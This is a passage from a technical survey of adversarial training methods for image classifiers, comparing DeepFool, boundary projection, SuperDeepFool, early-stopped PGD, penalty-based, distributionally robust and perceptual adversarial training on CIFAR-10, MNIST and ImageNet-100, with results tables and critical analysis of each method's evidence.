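A later experiment seems to contradict the DeepFool result. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, added 50,000 DeepFool images to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and retrained a VGG16 network on both. The retrained network correctly classified 90.1% of the DeepFool test images and 92.0% of the clean ones. But when they ran DeepFool again on the retrained network, it succeeded 99% of the time, as it had before. Carlini-Wagner examples gave nearly the same result, with 90.8% accuracy on the old adversarial images and a 99% success rate for new ones.

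Thakur and colleagues conclude that retraining did not work as a defence against these attacks, because an attacker can use the gradients of the retrained network to find new examples. An attacker can do this, but success rate is a poor measure here because DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner have no limit on perturbation size and so succeed on nearly every image against nearly any network. If retraining had doubled every margin, the success rate could still have been 99%. Thakur and colleagues did not compare perturbation sizes before and after retraining, so their result is compatible with the gain of 40% to 50% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured.

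Their experiment does show that accuracy on saved adversarial images is a poor measure of robustness. Retraining fixes the errors at those points, but the decision boundary may move only a short distance past them. To keep moving the boundary, the trainer has to run the attack again as the network changes.

### Training with boundary projection

Zhang and colleagues designed boundary projection to be fast enough for adversarial training. They trained their MNIST network, which had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, on adversarial examples from scratch. Their CIFAR-10 network had nine convolutional layers and reached 92.7% accuracy on clean images after ordinary training. They then fine-tuned it for 30 epochs, following the DDN recipe but using 20 attack steps per image instead of 100. They mention no training cap.

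They trained matching networks on DDN and FGSM examples, and separately trained the same architectures on PGD examples, following Madry and colleagues. They then tested the networks with three attacks of 100 steps each: boundary projection, DDN and an L2 version of PGD run at several radii. The distance in the table is the lowest average L2 norm any attack achieved. The other columns give the highest share of images on which a single attack fooled the network within an L2 distance of 2 on MNIST and 0.7 on CIFAR-10.

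| Training examples | MNIST: distance | MNIST: fooled within 2 | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: fooled within 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.37 | 91% | 0.21 | 98% |
| FGSM | 1.58 | 73% | 0.24 | 99% |
| DDN | 2.27 | 34% | 0.68 | 58% |
| Boundary projection | 2.73 | 27% | 0.69 | 59% |
| PGD | 2.00 | 51% | 0.87 | 43% |

Zhang and colleagues describe boundary projection as a better defence than DDN in most cases, forcing the attacker to use 20% more distortion. This is true on MNIST, but the two defences are nearly equal on CIFAR-10. Neither defence seems to have overfitted to the attack used in its training. On the network trained with boundary projection, the boundary projection attack still found some of the smallest perturbations, and DDN's results were close.

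PGD training did worst of the three iterative methods on MNIST and best on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result may again reflect a norm mismatch, since Madry and colleagues trained in L-infinity and these tests are in L2. If so, PGD training did best on CIFAR-10 despite the same mismatch.

The CIFAR-10 comparison is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the average perturbation length includes only images that the network classifies correctly, and Zhang and colleagues don't give the clean accuracy of the defended networks. If PGD training made the network misclassify more of the difficult images, excluding them raised its average. Second, the minimum-norm examples were not very close to minimal, because on undefended CIFAR-10 networks both attacks find much longer perturbations in 20 steps than in 100. So at least at the start of fine-tuning, both methods trained on points well past the nearest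 error.

### Training with SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10, the same architecture as the published DDN model, on CIFAR-10. After 200 epochs on clean images, they fine-tuned it for 60 epochs on SuperDeepFool examples, with at most six iterations per image and a cap of 2.6 on the L2 norm. The model reached 90.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 89.0% for the DDN model.

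The new model also had wider margins. The median perturbation found by SuperDeepFool was 1.01 on the new model and 0.73 on the DDN model. Attacks not used in training gave similar results, with respective medians of 1.06 and 0.71 for ALMA and 1.03 and 0.75 for FAB. Under FMN, both models had a median of 1.43, but FMN must have missed many closer errors, because the other attacks' medians were much lower. The new model also had less curvature relative to its gradient, averaging 1.7 compared with 4.3 for the DDN model.

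The gains under AutoAttack are less consistent. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 1,000 images per radius.

| Norm | Radius | DDN-trained | SuperDeepFool-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.3 | 78.1 | 83.1 |
| L2 | 0.4 | 73.0 | 79.7 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 67.5 | 68.1 |
| L2 | 0.6 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| L-infinity | 6/255 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 29.6 | 38.1 |
| L-infinity | 10/255 | 17.6 | 25.4 |

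At the standard L2 radius of 0.5, the lead is 0.6 points, or six images out of 1,000. The new model's accuracy falls by 11.6 points between radii 0.4 and 0.5 but only 4.2 points between 0.5 and 0.6. Robustness curves are usually smoother, so one of these figures may be wrong, or the images may differ between radii.

The median can be nearly 40% larger even though the gain at 0.5 is small, because the median depends on images whose margins are close to 1. The cap probably matters, since training with a cap of 2.6 instead of the DDN model's 1.0 could keep pushing the boundary outwards for images whose margins were already above 1. A test at a radius of 1.0 would show whether the gain is concentrated there. The new model was also fine-tuned for twice as many epochs, so this experiment doesn't show that SuperDeepFool caused its advantage.

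Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that simple adversarial training with their attack could outperform PGD training, but they did not train a PGD model. They chose the DDN model as their baseline because earlier work had found it more robust than a PGD-trained model. That finding came from the 2018 comparison between models trained for different norms, and the RobustBench ranking reverses it.

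The SuperDeepFool model can be roughly compared with the L2 models in that ranking. The ResNet-50 trained with PGD has the same clean accuracy, 90.8%, and its robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is 69.2%, compared with 68.1% for the SuperDeepFool model. The sample of 1,000 images may also have been slightly easy, since the DDN model scored 67.5% on it and 66.4% on RobustBench. SuperDeepFool training therefore seems roughly level with PGD training at this radius, or slightly behind it.

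**A warning about AutoAttack.** The same researchers built a faster ensemble, AutoAttack++, by replacing the targeted version of APGD with SuperDeepFool. They tested it on several published models at an L2 radius of 0.5:

| Model | AutoAttack | AutoAttack++ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, stopped early | 67.6 | 68.4 |
| DDN | 66.4 | 62.5 |
| MMA | 67.6 | 63.4 |

(The original table credits the second model to another paper, but both its clean accuracy and its AutoAttack score match the DDN entry on RobustBench.)

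If the reported scores are correct, AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the two models trained near the boundary by about four points, but not that of the PGD model. This would widen the PGD model's lead. However, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe AutoAttack and AutoAttack++ as similarly effective, and they report that SuperDeepFool and the attack it replaced fooled almost the same images in a sample of 1,000. A four-point gap is hard to reconcile with that, so the result needs an independent check. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give no AutoAttack++ score for their own model.

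### Stopping PGD soon after the label changes

A trainer can get examples near the boundary without a minimum-norm attack by running PGD and stopping it early. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, call this friendly adversarial training. Among all the points in the ball that the model misclassifies with some confidence, their objective picks the one with the lowest loss. In practice, they approximate it with a counter $\tau$:

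1. Run PGD as usual, and check the prediction before every step.
2. Once the model misclassifies the image, take $\tau$ more steps and stop.
3. If that never happens, return the image after the maximum number of steps.

Images with margins larger than the radius therefore get ordinary PGD examples. With a large enough $\tau$, so do all the others.

Suppose there are two classes separated by a flat boundary at an L-infinity distance of 3/255, and the lead falls by 1 for every 1/255 moved toward it. PGD takes steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. The last column gives the probability of the wrong class, which is also the magnitude of the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the lead.

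| Training example | Distance (in 1/255) | Lead | Cross-entropy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest boundary point | 3 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| $\tau = 0$ | 4 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| $\tau = 1$ | 6 | −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| Full PGD | 8 | −5 | 5.01 | 0.99 |

Early stopping doesn't search for the nearest error, and it never shortens a perturbation or corrects its direction. It can overshoot the boundary by up to one step, but the loss is still much lower than with full PGD.

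Robust accuracy depends only on whether the ball around an image contains an error, not on the model's confidence in it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use this to prove an upper bound on the share of images with an error inside the ball. The bound uses the lowest loss among the errors, plus a small constant, for images that have one, and the highest loss in the ball for the rest. It is tighter than the bound behind TRADES, which uses the highest loss for every image.

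But a tighter bound for the current weights does not guarantee a better update. After the model learns to classify the low-loss example correctly, errors may remain deeper inside the ball, in which case the image still counts as vulnerable.

Friendly training uses the same attack, norm and radius as PGD training and changes only when the attack stops, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the perturbation's length much better than the DDN experiments do. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\tau$. Clean accuracy fell steadily as $\tau$ grew. Robust accuracy rose at first but levelled off at a $\tau$ of about 2, after which further steps past the boundary lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness.

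They then trained larger networks and compared them with published results. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. The last column shows accuracy under an L-infinity attack that uses the Carlini-Wagner loss.

| Training | Training radius | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 46.8 |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 87.0 | 49.9 | 48.7 |
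| TRADES | about 8/255 | 84.9 | 56.6 | 54.5 |
| Friendly TRADES | 8/255 | 86.6 | 56.0 | 54.3 |
| Friendly TRADES | 16/255 | 84.4 | 57.1 | 54.4 |

At a radius of 8/255, early stopping added about two points of clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. Doubling the training radius traded that extra accuracy for more robustness. The resulting model performed better than one trained with plain PGD, but hardly differently from one trained with TRADES.

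These attacks are weaker than AutoAttack. MMA, the other method that trains near the boundary in L-infinity, lost much of its apparent robustness under stronger attacks, so the small differences in the table may also disappear under them. The PGD baseline was also weak by later standards. In the DyART experiments, PGD training reached 53.2% under AutoAttack, which is higher than friendly training's result here under 20-step PGD.

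Zhang, Xu and colleagues also varied the training radius on a ResNet-18. Ordinary PGD training failed above about 0.06 (15/255) because many PGD examples landed among the natural images of another class. Friendly training still worked at larger radii, although with $\tau = 3$ its performance dropped above 0.09. Both methods did poorly under the Carlini-Wagner loss above roughly 0.075.

Early stopping also saves backward passes. The saving is largest at the start of training, when most images need only a step or two. It shrinks as the model becomes more robust, and the average number of passes rises slightly each time the learning rate drops. On a GPU, the code has to remove finished images from the batch to get this benefit, because otherwise the whole batch keeps running until the last image finishes.

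The same stopping rule works with other training losses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) combines it with ARoW, stopping PGD two steps after the first error. Like TRADES, ARoW penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and adversarial images. It multiplies each image's penalty by the probability that the model gives to the wrong classes on the adversarial version. This weight is about one half for an example just past the boundary if only two classes matter, and near zero if the model still classifies the adversarial version correctly with high confidence.

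### A separate radius for each image

Instance-adaptive adversarial training, which Balaji and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives every image its own radius instead of stopping PGD early. MMA similarly uses the margin from the previous epoch as the radius for the next PGD run.

For the image with a margin of 0.1, PGD with a personal radius of 0.12 instead of the standard 0.5 finds the worst point at that distance, just beyond the boundary. If the margin later grows to 0.2, the radius has to grow too, or the attack will return images that the model already classifies correctly. Early stopping doesn't need a saved radius, because each run starts from the clean image and ends where the prediction changes. The advantage of a saved radius is that PGD can use all its steps to look for the best direction at that distance.

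### What clean accuracy costs in robustness

Near-boundary examples probably preserve clean accuracy because correcting them requires a smaller change to the model. In the example with a margin of 3/255, the full PGD example has seven times the loss of the nearest boundary point but only twice the slope. The cross-entropy slope can never exceed 1, so it soon stops growing much as an example moves deeper into the wrong class. The larger difference is in how far the boundary must move. Correcting the PGD example means moving it from 3/255 to beyond 8/255, while correcting the nearest example takes only a tiny shift.

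If the boundary moves from 3/255 to 4/255, the image is still vulnerable at every distance from 4/255 to 8/255, so robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't change. Near-boundary training has to cover the rest of the ball in stages, with new examples at each stage. It may never cover the whole ball if training ends too soon or if images from another class move the boundary back. The effect of those images matters more when the adversarial example has a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.99.

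The results for $\tau = 0$ fit this explanation. Stopping at the first error gave the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy, and taking one more step lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. DDN training showed the same pattern when compared with PGD training with the same limit.

A larger radius or cap can compensate, because it lets the examples move outwards as the margins grow. It also lets training continue on images that already have wide margins, and SuperDeepFool's cap of 2.6 may have helped in this way. But there is still a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Doubling the radius in friendly TRADES from 8/255 to 16/255 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 1.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points.

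## Training with a penalty on perturbation size

Early stopping and personal radii both adapt the size of a PGD perturbation to the image. A trainer can also do this with no radius at all, by subtracting a charge for size from the loss. The attack inside the training loop then solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; J(x+\delta, y, \theta) - \lambda\, c(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

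where $c$ measures the size of the perturbation, usually as its L2 norm or the square of that norm. The weight $\lambda$ is the same for every image. It multiplies the size, so a larger $\lambda$ gives smaller perturbations, unlike the penalty weight $C$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The Carlini-Wagner search converges to an image at the decision boundary. In training with a penalty on perturbation size, the loss keeps rising beyond the boundary and $\lambda$ stays fixed, so the training example can be an image the model still classifies correctly or one far inside another class's region.

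### A loss with constant slope

Suppose the loss is the lead with its sign reversed. It starts at $-m$ and rises by $g$ per unit of L2 distance. With a squared penalty, the objective at distance $t$ is

$$gt - m - \lambda t^2$$

which is highest at $t = g/(2\lambda)$. The nearest error is at $m/g$. For two images with a lead of 2, and with $\lambda = 1$, the attacks give perturbations of these lengths:

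| Slope $g$ | Squared penalty | Minimum-norm attack | PGD, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

A steeper loss makes the penalised perturbation longer and the minimum-norm perturbation shorter. The penalised attack moves the first image a quarter of the way to the boundary and the second image four times the distance to the boundary. The two attacks produce the same perturbation only if $\lambda = g^2/(2m)$, which is 0.25 for the first image and 4 for the second.

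As the model improves, the minimum-norm perturbation grows with the margin, but the penalised perturbation shrinks if training makes the loss flatter. To keep increasing the margin, a trainer may therefore have to lower $\lambda$ during training.

If the penalty uses the norm instead of its square, the objective is $(g - \lambda)t - m$. The best perturbation is zero when $g$ is below $\lambda$ and grows without limit when $g$ is above $\lambda$. In practice, curvature in the loss, the pixel limits or the number of attack steps must stop this growth, so the step size can matter as much as $\lambda$.

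### Distributionally robust training

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) showed in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that training with the squared penalty can come with a robustness guarantee. They consider an attacker who may move every image, as long as the average squared distance stays below a budget $\rho$. This limits the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. The attacker can use most of the budget on the images where perturbations raise the loss most.

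Solving this problem directly is intractable for deep networks. Replacing the budget with a price $\lambda$ splits it into a separate penalised problem for each image, which leads to a simple training loop:

1. Start from a clean training image.
2. Take 15 gradient steps to raise the loss minus $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the original.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss at the resulting image.

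The guarantee requires a smooth loss, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. If $\lambda$ is above $K/2$, the squared penalty makes the objective strictly concave in the perturbation, so gradient ascent can find its single maximum. (The paper's general condition is $\lambda \geq K$, because it allows size measures with half the curvature of the squared L2 distance.) Training then approaches a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary training on a non-convex loss.

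If $\lambda$ is too small, gradient ascent can stop at a poor local maximum, even for a two-class linear classifier. The curvature of this classifier's cross-entropy is at most $g^2/4$, where $g$ is the slope, so the guarantee requires $\lambda > g^2/8$, or $\lambda > 2$ for a slope of 4. With $\lambda = 1$ and a lead of 3.5, the objective has two peaks. Gradient ascent with small steps stops at the first, at a distance of 0.08, where the objective is 0.03. The higher peak is at a distance of 1.98, where the objective is 0.51. With $\lambda = 3$ there is only one peak, but it is 0.02 from the original image, so the guarantee covers only small perturbations.

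The gradients of ReLU networks can jump, so no $\lambda$ is large enough for the guarantee to hold. Sinha and colleagues instead use the exponential linear unit, which is smooth. In a test on two-dimensional data arranged in rings, the smooth network learned a symmetric boundary, while a ReLU network trained in the same way did not. The guarantee also fails for a squared L-infinity penalty, which doesn't add curvature in every direction.

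**The certificate.** The same penalised objective gives an upper bound on the loss under attack. If $\phi_\lambda(x)$ is its highest value for image $x$, then the average worst-case loss within an L2 radius $r$ is at most

$$\lambda r^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_\lambda(x_i)$$

For example, with $\lambda = 0.4$, $r = 0.5$ and an average $\phi_\lambda$ of 0.04, the bound is 0.14. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so at most about 20% of the images can have an error within a distance of 0.5. An ordinary attack can't give such a bound. But the bound is valid only if the attack finds the true peak for every image. In the example with two peaks, gradient ascent would find 0.03 instead of 0.51, and the bound would be too low.

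On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues set $\lambda$ to about 0.37. The objective had the required curvature for 98% of the training images, so even this experiment did not fully meet the condition. When they halved $\lambda$ to train against larger perturbations, the condition failed for more than 10% of the images. They describe the method as a heuristic like any other when it is used against these larger perturbations.

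The penalty-trained model was compared with models trained on one-step, iterated and PGD examples, with the radius for those attacks set to the root-mean-square distance of the penalty-based attack. Every model had at least 99% accuracy on clean examples. The penalty-trained model was the most robust to small perturbations, but did worse than models trained on L-infinity attacks when the test perturbations were large. It took 5 to 10 times as long to train as a model with ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

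The tests used one-step attacks and iterative attacks with 15 steps, three years before AutoAttack appeared. Sinha and colleagues found that their training made gradients near the original images much smaller, and attributed the defence against gradient-based attacks to this. But gradients can be small either because a model is robust or because its errors are hard for gradient-based attacks to find, and 15 steps may not be enough to distinguish the two. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the certificate, which doesn't depend on the strength of a test attack when its conditions hold.

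### Perceptual adversarial training

An L2 penalty is the same for a barely visible change and an obvious one of equal length. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, 2020) instead measured size with LPIPS, the feature-based distance that Rony and colleagues later used to test ALMA. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of original and attacked images for seven types of attack. LPIPS distances based on AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people judged different.

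Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), is a fixed-budget method that uses a penalty because projection onto an LPIPS ball is difficult. The training attack maximises

$$-L(x') - \lambda \max\left(0,\; d(x', x) - \epsilon\right)$$

where $d$ is the LPIPS distance. The penalty applies only beyond the radius $\epsilon$, so perturbations inside the ball are free. If the loss rises by 4 per unit of LPIPS distance, the best point is on the surface of the ball for any $\lambda$ above 4. For a smaller $\lambda$, the search has a reason to leave the ball.

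For evaluation, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack tries up to five values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100 and projects the result back into the ball. Training uses a faster version with a single run of ten steps:

1. Add a little random noise to the image.
2. Raise $\lambda$ exponentially towards 10 and cut the step size from $\epsilon$ towards $\epsilon/10$.
3. Compute the gradient of the penalised objective and rescale it to length 1.
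4. Test a small move in that direction to see how quickly the LPIPS distance changes, then take a step of the intended LPIPS length.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and return the last image without projecting it.

If the network being trained also measures the LPIPS distance, the attack needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with 10 of each for ten-step PGD. Measuring the distance with a separate AlexNet takes more passes.

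The fast attack can end well outside its radius. If the loss rises at a constant rate of 4 along a straight line, $\lambda$ passes 4 only at the seventh step of the printed schedule. By then the perturbation has reached $2.9\epsilon$, and the last four steps are too short to bring it back below $2.3\epsilon$. With a rate of 1, the same schedule ends at about $1.1\epsilon$. The attack therefore behaves partly like one with no radius, producing longer perturbations where the loss is steeper.

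Much of PAT's robustness at the nominal radius of 0.5 comes from this overshoot, that is, from training on larger perturbations than the radius allows. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a projection to the training attack at $\epsilon = 0.5$, the share of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly under each of four attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Training without projection at $\epsilon = 0.4$ gave a similar 4.9%. They conclude that leaving out the projection increases the effective radius.

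The rising $\lambda$ is harder to assess because it seems to help only when the steps also shrink. With shrinking steps, it raised the same measure from 8.1% to 21.9%, but with a constant step size, it lowered the measure from 19.6% to 17.2%.

The table compares PAT with other training methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50. Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack for the L2 and L-infinity columns. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly, and the recolouring attack maps colours to similar ones. The last column gives the share of images that each model classified correctly under all four attacks.

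| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| PGD, L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| PAT, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

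PAT was much more robust than PGD training to the spatial and recolouring attacks, which it had not trained on. It matched the robustness of training on the worst of the four attacks in about a quarter of the time. But it scored 13 points lower than PGD training against L2 attacks, so it is a poor choice if L2 robustness is the only goal. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the PAT model classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five test attacks, compared with 12.3% for the model trained with L2 PGD.

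None of these models withstood the stronger perceptual attack. At an AlexNet distance of 0.5, the two PAT models kept 2.1% and 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, people noticed a difference in 27% of the image pairs that this attack produced at the same distance, which means many of the successful changes were hard to see.

### A penalty with no radius

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021) argue in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* that a simpler penalty may work better than LPIPS. They drop the perceptual distance and the radius, and maximise $-L(x+\delta) - \lambda\|\delta\|_2$. They avoid the Carlini-Wagner search over weights because it is slow and because they expect training on minimal perturbations to give little protection against larger ones. To test that expectation, they trained a model on Carlini-Wagner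 examples using only three CIFAR-10 classes. Its accuracy fell faster than that of models trained in other ways as the L2 test radius grew.

The attack starts from random noise and takes five steps. The weight rises from 0.1 to 0.63 times its nominal value, while the step size falls from $\alpha$ to $0.16\alpha$. At each step, the attack divides the gradient of the penalised objective by its largest entry, so no pixel value changes by more than the current step size.

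This norm isn't squared, so a loss with constant slope gives no finite solution, and the steps have to limit the perturbation. Together they can move a pixel value by at most

$$(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.16)\,\alpha \approx 2.44\,\alpha$$

beyond the initial noise. Consider a single pixel with a nominal $\lambda$ of 1. If the loss has a slope of 1, every step goes outwards and the perturbation reaches $2.44\alpha$. A slope of 10 gives exactly the same result. With a slope of 0.3, the last two steps go back and the perturbation ends at $1.62\alpha$. So the method has no stated radius, but the step size sets an L-infinity limit.

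Azizmalayeri and Rohban found that the perturbations were larger for images the model classified correctly with high confidence, and close to zero for images it confidently misclassified. Minimum-norm attacks treat these images similarly, even though the slope has the opposite effect. To see how much the varying size matters, they also trained with PGD using smaller radii for images with a low probability of the correct class. This raised average accuracy against attack types not used in training by 0.8 points for L2 PGD and 3.7 points for L-infinity PGD. The penalised method was 7.7 points ahead of L2 PGD, so the varying size doesn't seem to explain most of that lead.

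The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18. They tried to tune the methods to similar clean accuracy. The last column shows the average accuracy over seven tests, including spatial, recolouring and JPEG-based attacks, Gaussian noise and blurring.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Seven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 72.2 | 42.4 | 46.3 | 36.1 |
| MMA, L2 | 82.1 | 47.7 | 50.8 | 45.2 |
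| PGD, L2 | 78.6 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 47.7 |
| PGD, L-infinity | 80.0 | 53.4 | 38.5 | 40.8 |
| PAT | 80.3 | 43.2 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| L2 penalty | 80.4 | 48.1 | 54.2 | 55.4 |

The penalised method had the highest average on the seven tests, 5.9 points above PAT. The lead was 4.2 points without noise and blurring, which are random or fixed changes rather than attacks. PAT did better against the spatial attack (45.3% versus 41.6%). On ImageNet-100, the penalised method led PAT by 3.2 points on average. Its training attack takes about half as long as ten-step PGD.

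These averages are not comparable with the "all four" column for PAT. Each attack can fool a different set of images, so a model that averages 55% accuracy might classify far fewer than 55% of images correctly under every attack. Azizmalayeri and Rohban report a "union mean", but it is also an average over attacks.

The table also compares DDN and PGD training on the same type of network, which is rare. DDN did worse than L2 PGD in every column, but its clean accuracy was 6 points lower despite the attempt to match the models. The published DDN model had 89% clean accuracy, so the settings used here may have been poor.

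### Does a fixed weight limit unseen attacks?

Azizmalayeri and Rohban explain the result with the envelope theorem, which describes how the best value of a constrained problem changes as the constraint loosens. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the highest loss within an L2 radius $\epsilon$. If the penalised attack finds its maximum at radius $\epsilon^{\star}$, then

$$V'(\epsilon^{\star}) = \lambda$$

because at that point a slightly longer perturbation must gain exactly as much loss as it costs. Now suppose another type of attack produces a perturbation of L2 norm $\epsilon'$. Its loss can't exceed $V(\epsilon')$, and for a nearby radius

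$$V(\epsilon') \approx V(\epsilon^{\star}) + \lambda(\epsilon' - \epsilon^{\star})$$

If training has lowered $V(\epsilon^{\star})$ to 0.5 and the other perturbation is 0.2 longer, the estimate is 0.58 with $\lambda = 0.4$ and 0.9 with $\lambda = 2$. A small $\lambda$ therefore seems to protect the model against attacks of slightly different sizes, whatever form they take.

The equation fixes the rate at which the worst loss grows with the radius, but not the radius. For example, suppose two images have $V(\epsilon) = 4\epsilon - \epsilon^2$ and $V(\epsilon) = 2\epsilon - \epsilon^2$, up to their respective peaks. With $\lambda = 1$, the first gets a radius of 1.5 and the second a radius of 0.5. The worst loss grows at the same rate at both radii, but at a common radius of 1 the rates are 2 and 0. A squared penalty doesn't equalise the rates either, because it sets $V'(\epsilon^{\star}) =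 2\lambda\epsilon^{\star}$, which depends on the radius.

The argument also requires the two perturbations to have similar L2 norms. Laidlaw and colleagues found that L2 distances vary widely between types of attack, even when people find the changes about equally visible. The estimate can therefore fail to be useful for spatial and recolouring attacks, even though these attacks motivate this kind of protection.

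There is a more direct test in Azizmalayeri and Rohban's measurements of the growth rate on trained CIFAR-10 models:

| Training | Mean rate | Standard deviation | Seven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 0.38 | 0.43 | 55.4 |
| PGD, L-infinity | 0.63 | 0.54 | 40.8 |
| PAT | 0.76 | 0.90 | 49.4 |
| PGD, L2 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 47.7 |
| DDN | 1.14 | 0.84 | 36.1 |
| MMA, L2 | 1.65 | 1.72 | 45.2 |

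The penalised model has the lowest average rate, as predicted. But its standard deviation is larger than its mean, so the fixed weight did not equalise the rate across images. Relative to the mean, the rate varied more than in the DDN and both PGD models. This is unsurprising because a five-step attack with a changing weight rarely reaches the exact maximum, and every weight update changes the loss.

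The average rate is also only loosely related to accuracy on the seven tests. L-infinity PGD has the second-lowest rate but also the second-lowest accuracy, while MMA has the highest rate and does better than DDN. If the rates are for the attack's logit-based loss, they depend on the scale of the logits, as penalty weights do. The envelope theorem may explain part of the advantage, but these measurements don't establish this.

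Azizmalayeri and Rohban tested L2 and L-infinity robustness with 40 steps of PGD instead of AutoAttack. They also found a stronger attack, which uses the gradient's actual values instead of its signs. It lowered the L2 PGD model's accuracy from 45.6% to 43.1% at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, and from 18.0% to 10.6% at 16/255. They report this attack for the PGD models but not for their own, so the penalised model's robust accuracy is probably overstated by an unknown amount.

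Their experiments also provide a later, though not stricter, test of PAT. PAT scored 43.2% against L-infinity attacks and 46.2% against L2 attacks, compared with 30.2% and 34.9% under AutoAttack for the original version that measured distance with its own network. The higher scores don't show that the original tests underestimated PAT, because the networks, training settings and attacks all differ.

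### Keeping the label instead of changing it

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Auto-Augment with Label Preservation*, adapt the fast perceptual attack for a use outside robustness, generating extra training images. They swap the roles of the attack's two terms, maximising the LPIPS distance from the original image and adding a penalty if the log-probability of the true label falls by more than a small margin.

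The aim is to improve accuracy on clean images, especially when labels are scarce or wrong. On CIFAR-100 with only 400 labelled images, adding these examples to an existing semi-supervised method raised accuracy from 49.3% to 56.2%. The gains were smaller on medical images, at 1.6 points for a ResNet-18 on retinal scans and 0.1 points on pathology slides. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the extra images made the models more robust to attacks.
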